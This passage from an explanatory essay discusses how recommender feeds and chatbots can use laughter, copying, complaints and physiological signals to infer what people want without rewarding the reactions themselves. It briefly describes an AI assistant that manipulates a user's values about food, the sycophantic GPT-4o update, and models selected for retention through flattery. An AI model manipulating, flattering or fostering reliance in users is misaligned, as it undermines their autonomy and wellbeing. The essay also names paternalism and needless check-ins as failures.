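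A system can also change the values a person uses when she reflects. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned from training that soothing her worries about her health will satisfy her more than encouraging her to eat well. Eventually she eats badly, feels no guilt and approves of the assistant's influence. Suppose someone then explains to her exactly how the assistant changed her mind, and she still approves. Her endorsement is informed and reflective, but the earlier Alice would have been horrified by the outcome.

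Siding with the earlier Alice in every such case would rule out too much. A student who finds jazz unbearable may take a course on it, come to love it and be grateful to her teacher. If only her original taste counted, the teacher would have done her no good. The student and Alice both change under someone's influence and approve of the change afterward, so their approval doesn't distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues notice the same thing about Bob, since influencing him can seem desirable when the same numbers come with a different story.

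The cases differ in how the change came about. The student chose the course knowing it might change her taste, and she could argue with the teacher or leave. Alice had asked for help resisting unhealthy food, and the assistant wore down her reasons for resisting it. Endorsement therefore has to cover the influence as well as the result, and asking beforehand is better than asking only afterward. John Christman's test is whether a person would feel alienated from an attitude if she learned how she acquired it. This test covers the influence, but only after it has worked. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models should also represent people's preferences about how their own preferences change, which theirs can do only indirectly.

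Asking a person's permission beforehand has limits too, because the system could influence her answer. It could also lead her, through many small changes that she agrees to one at a time, to a view she would have rejected at the start.

Considered approval is harder to manufacture than a laugh. If a woman laughs at a clip that humiliates a stranger, a feed can make her laugh again with another well-timed cruel joke. To get her considered approval, it would have to mislead her about what it was showing her or change what she thinks about humiliating strangers. A friend who remembers what she used to say about such clips might notice.

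## Uses of reactions that do not treat them as approval

If a feed is rewarded for laughter, anything that makes people laugh raises the reward, including tricks. Designers can instead have the system use laughs to estimate what the viewer wants. The system then picks clips by that estimate, so a laugh affects its choices only by changing the estimate.

### The reaction as an observation

Let w stand for whether the woman approves of cruel jokes, and c for the circumstances in which she laughed. If the circumstances don't depend on whether she approves, Bayes' rule gives

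P(w | laugh, c) ∝ P(laugh | w, c) P(w)

The c lets the system account for other causes of the laugh. Suppose, as before, that people watching alone laugh at 80% of the cruel jokes they approve of and 50% of the rest, so that a laugh raises the chance of approval from 50% to 62%. In a room full of laughing friends, they might laugh at 95% and 90%, and a laugh would raise the chance from 50% to only 51%. A system that used laughter as its reward would count both laughs equally.

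Inference also removes much of the incentive to provoke laughs. With the original rates, she laughs at 65% of the jokes, which raises the estimate to 62%, and stays silent at the other 35%, which lowers it to 29%. The average, weighted by how often each happens, is 50%, the same as the starting estimate. So a system with the right rates can't expect to raise its estimate by showing her a joke.

This protection depends on the rates being right. If a clip has a laugh track that makes everybody laugh, and the system still uses the rates for ordinary clips, its estimate will rise to 62% every time. The system can then be misled much like one rewarded for laughter.

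Engineers therefore need a model of how people's behavior depends on what they want. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a general one. They treat a piece of behavior as a choice from a set of options, even if the person never thought of it that way, and assume that people tend to choose the better option:

P(a | r) = exp(β r(a)) / Σ exp(β r(a′))

Here a is what the person did, r is one hypothesis about what she wants, and r(a) is how good the result of a would be if r were true. The sum covers all her options. The number β represents how reliably people choose the better option, and when β is zero they choose at random. The system calculates this probability for every hypothesis and then applies Bayes' rule.

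Jeon and colleagues give the example of a person who switches off a robot in a panic. She could press the switch, which leaves the robot standing still, or do nothing, which lets it carry on. The robot should therefore infer that standing still was better than what it was about to do, and avoid that action in future. She only meant to stop the robot, but she also "leaked" information about what she wants. Jeon and colleagues find the same kind of information in a row of shoes by the door, since somebody must have wanted them tidy.

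The woman's forty seconds fit this model fairly well, because she could have swiped. Suppose staying is better than swiping by 1 if she wants such clips and worse by 1 if she doesn't, and that the two possibilities are equally likely at first. Her staying then raises the chance that she wants them from 50% to 73% if β is 1, but only to 55% if β is 0.2 because people in feeds barely consider whether to swipe.

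Her laugh doesn't fit the model because she had no options to choose from. The model also assumes that people choose better options more often, so staying on a clip can never be evidence that someone doesn't want it. Yet people may stare longest at what they most dislike. To interpret reactions like these, engineers would need real figures in place of the invented laughter rates. Jeon and colleagues accept that their model won't cover every kind of feedback, and they warn that a robot with a wrong model of people may infer a worse goal than a designer could have written by hand.

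### Copied answers and silence

Systems can also misread the absence of a reaction. When someone copies a chatbot's answer, she probably found it useful, but most people who like an answer don't copy it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat a copy as the joint result of liking the answer and bothering to act:

copy = liking × acting

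Each factor is 1 or 0, so a copy appears in only one of four cases.

| | Would act on this kind of answer | Wouldn't act |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the answer | Copy | No copy |
| Dislikes the answer | No copy | No copy |

Let a be the chance that a user likes an answer and t the chance that she would act on one of that kind. If she doesn't copy it, the chance that she liked it is

a(1 − t) / (1 − at)

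Suppose users like 70% of answers and never copy the ones they dislike. They might copy 80% of the factual answers they like, since people often paste those into documents, and the chance that a user liked an uncopied factual answer would then be 32%. In casual conversation, they might copy only 5% of the answers they like, and the chance would be 69%. A system that treated every uncopied answer as a failure would count almost all conversational answers as failures, even though users liked most of them.

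Wang and colleagues trained one model to estimate whether a user liked an answer and another to estimate whether the user would act, and used both to divide the uncopied answers among the three remaining cases. They tested the method on three datasets in which answers already had ratings, simulating which answers users would have copied. A reward model that treated silence as dislike explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in the true ratings. A reward model trained with their method explained 31%, 52% and 79%.

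These tests simulated copying with the same rule that the method assumes. Real copy rates are also ambiguous. If users copy 14% of some kind of answer, they might like 70% of those answers and copy 20% of the ones they like, or like 20% and copy 70% of those. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the estimated probabilities of the four cases are correct. A company would probably need to survey some users to check those estimates.

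The method also assumes that users never copy answers they dislike. Wang and colleagues mention accidental clicks as an exception, and a user might also copy a bad answer to show a colleague how bad it is. The equivalent assumption about laughter would be false, because people laugh at jokes they disapprove of. The method could stop a feed from counting a viewer's silence during a comedy as dislike, but it would still count the woman's laughter as approval.

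Some signals that people give in passing are much easier to interpret. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train chatbots on users' replies. In their example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. The model recalculates how likely it would have been to write each word of its answer if it had seen the complaint first. Training then makes the model less likely to write the words whose probability fell. After training on 14,000 real conversations, an 8-billion-parameter model's score on an instruction-following test rose from 83.9 to 85.0.

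Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealized assumptions, this training increases a hidden reward representing what the user wants. The user meant to tell the chatbot what was wrong, though she wasn't trying to train it. Her complaint describes the fault, so the system doesn't have to infer which part of the answer she minded.

### Warnings and second opinions

A reaction can be useful without being evidence of approval. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) used a weakening fingertip pulse as a warning of danger. Fear diverts blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, which weakens the pulse in the fingertips. Four people each drove a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes with a sensor on one finger. In one recording, the driver's pulse began to weaken before the car hit a wall.

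The researchers trained a neural network to predict the strength of the pulse from the view through the windshield. A self-driving program then learned to drive in the same simulator, with this reward:

reward = λ × task + (1 − λ) × calm

"Task" is progress at driving, such as speed, and "calm" is the predicted pulse, scaled from 0 (frightened) to 1 (relaxed). Nobody had to sit in the car while the program learned. The table uses invented values to show how λ affects what the program learns.

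| Situation | Task | Calm | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely moving | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Driving in the open | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Driving close to a wall | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 1 |

With λ at 0, the program does best by hardly moving, and McDuff and Kapoor saw this behavior when they gave the task little or no weight. With λ at 1, the program gets no warning before it hits the wall and has to learn from the penalty. Intermediate values such as 0.25 worked best in the experiments. The predicted pulse helped more than a simple measure of distance to the wall, perhaps because sharp turns at speed also frightened the drivers.

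The reaction is still part of the reward here, so this isn't the kind of inference Jeon and colleagues describe. Using fear avoids some of the problems with laughter because researchers can check it against crashes. If the predicted pulse had weakened at harmless shadows, the program would have driven badly and researchers could have found out why. No comparable event would show whether a laugh meant approval. The evidence is limited because the reported driving results used a network trained on a single driver.

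Reactions can also be used to check ratings. For *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*, Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023) filmed 194 people playing two games of Space Invaders alongside a computer-controlled ship. In one game, the ship came over to help before it had shot all of its own enemies, and in the other it shot them first. After each game, the players answered questions about the ship, such as how annoying it was, and at the end they said which behavior they preferred.

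The researchers tried to predict that final preference with four standard machine-learning methods. They evaluated the predictions with an F1 score averaged over the three possible answers (early help, late help or no preference). Guessing scored about 0.3, and predictions from the survey answers alone scored between 0.50 and 0.52. Adding face, head and eye movements raised the score to between 0.54 and 0.56 for three methods and lowered it to 0.47 for the fourth.

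The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The study reports the best result from many ways of preparing the data, and there were more ways to prepare the recordings than to prepare the survey answers, so the recordings were more likely to produce a good result by chance. Survey answers also remained the most important input. Candon and colleagues hope that reading reactions will reduce the need to question people repeatedly, which can annoy them.

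A designer could use the same recordings more cautiously. If a player rated the ship highly but scowled whenever it came over, the system could ask her about it again, since she might have been scowling at the enemies or being polite in the survey. The study didn't test this, but the scowl would only have to show which answer is worth checking, as gaze can show when a choice between two pictures is doubtful.

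A long session, like a wince, can be a reason to pause and ask the user a question. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) introduced a reminder that appears during long sessions and asks whether it is a good time for a break. This is a modest use of session length, since the company doesn't have to decide whether a long conversation is good or bad for a user before asking, and the user can continue by pressing a button.

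### When to ask

Asking has a cost, so a designer has to decide when a question is worthwhile. Suppose the woman has said nothing to the feed and her laugh makes it 62% likely that she approves of cruel jokes. For simplicity, assume that she wants more of them if and only if she approves. Showing her more is worth 1 if she wants them and −3 if she doesn't, and showing her none is worth 0. Using the unrounded probability, 8/13, the expected value of showing more is

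8/13 × 1 − 5/13 × 3 ≈ −0.54

She probably approves, but the feed should not show her more on this evidence, because showing more without asking is worthwhile only if the chance that she approves exceeds 75%.

If the feed asks her whether she wants the jokes and she answers truthfully, it shows them only if she does. The value of asking is then about 0.62 minus the nuisance of the question. If that nuisance is as bad as losing a tenth of the benefit of the jokes, asking has a value of 0.52, far better than either alternative. If the nuisance is greater than 0.62, the feed should drop the jokes without asking.

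More generally, let p be the chance that she wants the jokes and k the cost of asking. Asking is worth p − k, dropping the jokes is worth 0, and showing them is worth p − 3(1 − p). So asking is best when

k < p < 1 − k/3

| Cost of asking | Drop the jokes if p is below | Ask if p is between | Show them if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 10% and 97% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 30% and 90% | 90% |
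| 0.6 | 60% | 60% and 80% | 80% |
| 0.75 or more | 75% | Never ask | 75% |

These values are for a standing policy of showing her such jokes. If the policy covers fifty clips, each wanted clip is worth only 0.02, and asking about a single clip gains about 0.01, much less than a burden of 0.1 from the question. A feed should therefore ask rarely, and about kinds of clip rather than single clips. People who tire of constant questions will start pressing whichever button dismisses them.

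Jeon and colleagues suggest that a robot choose the kind of feedback expected to be most informative, after allowing for the person's time. In their tests, asking people for demonstrations worked best when the robot had little information, and asking them to compare two options worked best later.

The calculation can favor asking someone again after she has already answered. Suppose the woman told the feed she wants no cruel jokes, and a laugh then raises the chance that she approves from 10% to 15%. After subtracting 0.1 for the burden of being asked, asking is worth 0.05, so by this calculation the feed should ask her again. It might do this every time she laughed at something cruel. But a company that keeps reopening her decision because she laughed isn't respecting it. It would be better to leave the setting where she can find it and let her change it herself.

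Companies can also steer the answers. Suppose a fraction s of the people who don't want the jokes say yes anyway, because the "yes" button is larger or the question asks whether they "enjoy comedy." Asking is then worth

p − 3(1 − p)s − k

With p at 62% and k at 0.1, the question becomes worse than useless when s exceeds about 45%. The company would also have a record of people agreeing to what they didn't want, which is harder to challenge than a record of their laughter. Even a well-meant question can limit people's answers. In OpenAI's illustration of its break reminder, the two buttons are labeled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful." Neither suits a user who wants to stop because the conversation was not helpful.

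### What AI companies say they aim for

AI companies now publish statements that reject engagement as a goal in itself. In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document used in training, Anthropic asks its Claude models to avoid sycophancy and not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection." For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has said she wants to improve her programming might not endorse relying on Claude to write it for her.

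Askell and colleagues want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend does them good, not out of compulsion. If a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the user having other sources of support. This standard is close to reflective endorsement, but Claude usually has to guess what a person would endorse, often from a single conversation.

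In a 2025 statement, OpenAI described success as users leaving with what they came for, rather than as time spent or clicks. It added that less time in the product often means the product worked. However, the company also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful to them. As with feeds, some people may return out of habit.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's public specification of how its models should behave. In the specification, OpenAI commits to optimizing responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site." The commitment permits optimizing for time that benefits the user, so how much it restricts OpenAI depends on how the company decides which time is beneficial.

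These documents are evidence of what the companies intend, but both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described. OpenAI gives several reasons, including that training can teach the wrong behavior by accident. One example is the sycophantic GPT-4o update. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that OpenAI's specification already prohibited sycophancy when the company released the update. OpenAI says that it has since changed how it uses feedback. It also tests models against the specification and reports broad improvement over time, but these tests use a small number of prepared scenarios for each rule and can't show whether months of use leave someone more dependent than she would like.

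Removing engagement from the reward may not be enough either. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that companies can also select for retention by comparing versions of a model on real users. Suppose a company trains ten versions without any reward for engagement and releases whichever one brings the most people back. If one version flatters users slightly more and they return for the flattery, the company will release it. The post describes a risk but doesn't show that any company has done this. Outsiders could better judge whether it happens if companies published the test results that decided each release, including those for any version they rejected despite higher retention.

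### Who decides that a laugh doesn't count

A system that discounts reactions can become paternalistic. Someone chose the loss of 3 in the joke calculation. If the loss is L, the feed shows her the jokes without asking only when the chance that she wants them exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 75% when L is 3 and 95% when L is 19. A designer who dislikes cruel humor could set L so high that no amount of laughter would meet the threshold, and describe this as caution about weak evidence.

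Anthropic and OpenAI both recognize the danger of paternalism. Askell and colleagues treat moralizing, condescension and unnecessary check-ins as failures, and want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT should help people think through a personal decision, such as whether to leave a partner, without making it for them.

Overriding a reaction isn't always paternalistic. If the woman has asked not to see cruel jokes, a feed that ignores her laughter follows her decision. If she has said nothing, and the feed withholds the jokes because its designers believe she would disapprove of them on reflection, it should notify her that it is withholding a kind of clip that makes her laugh and let her turn those clips back on.
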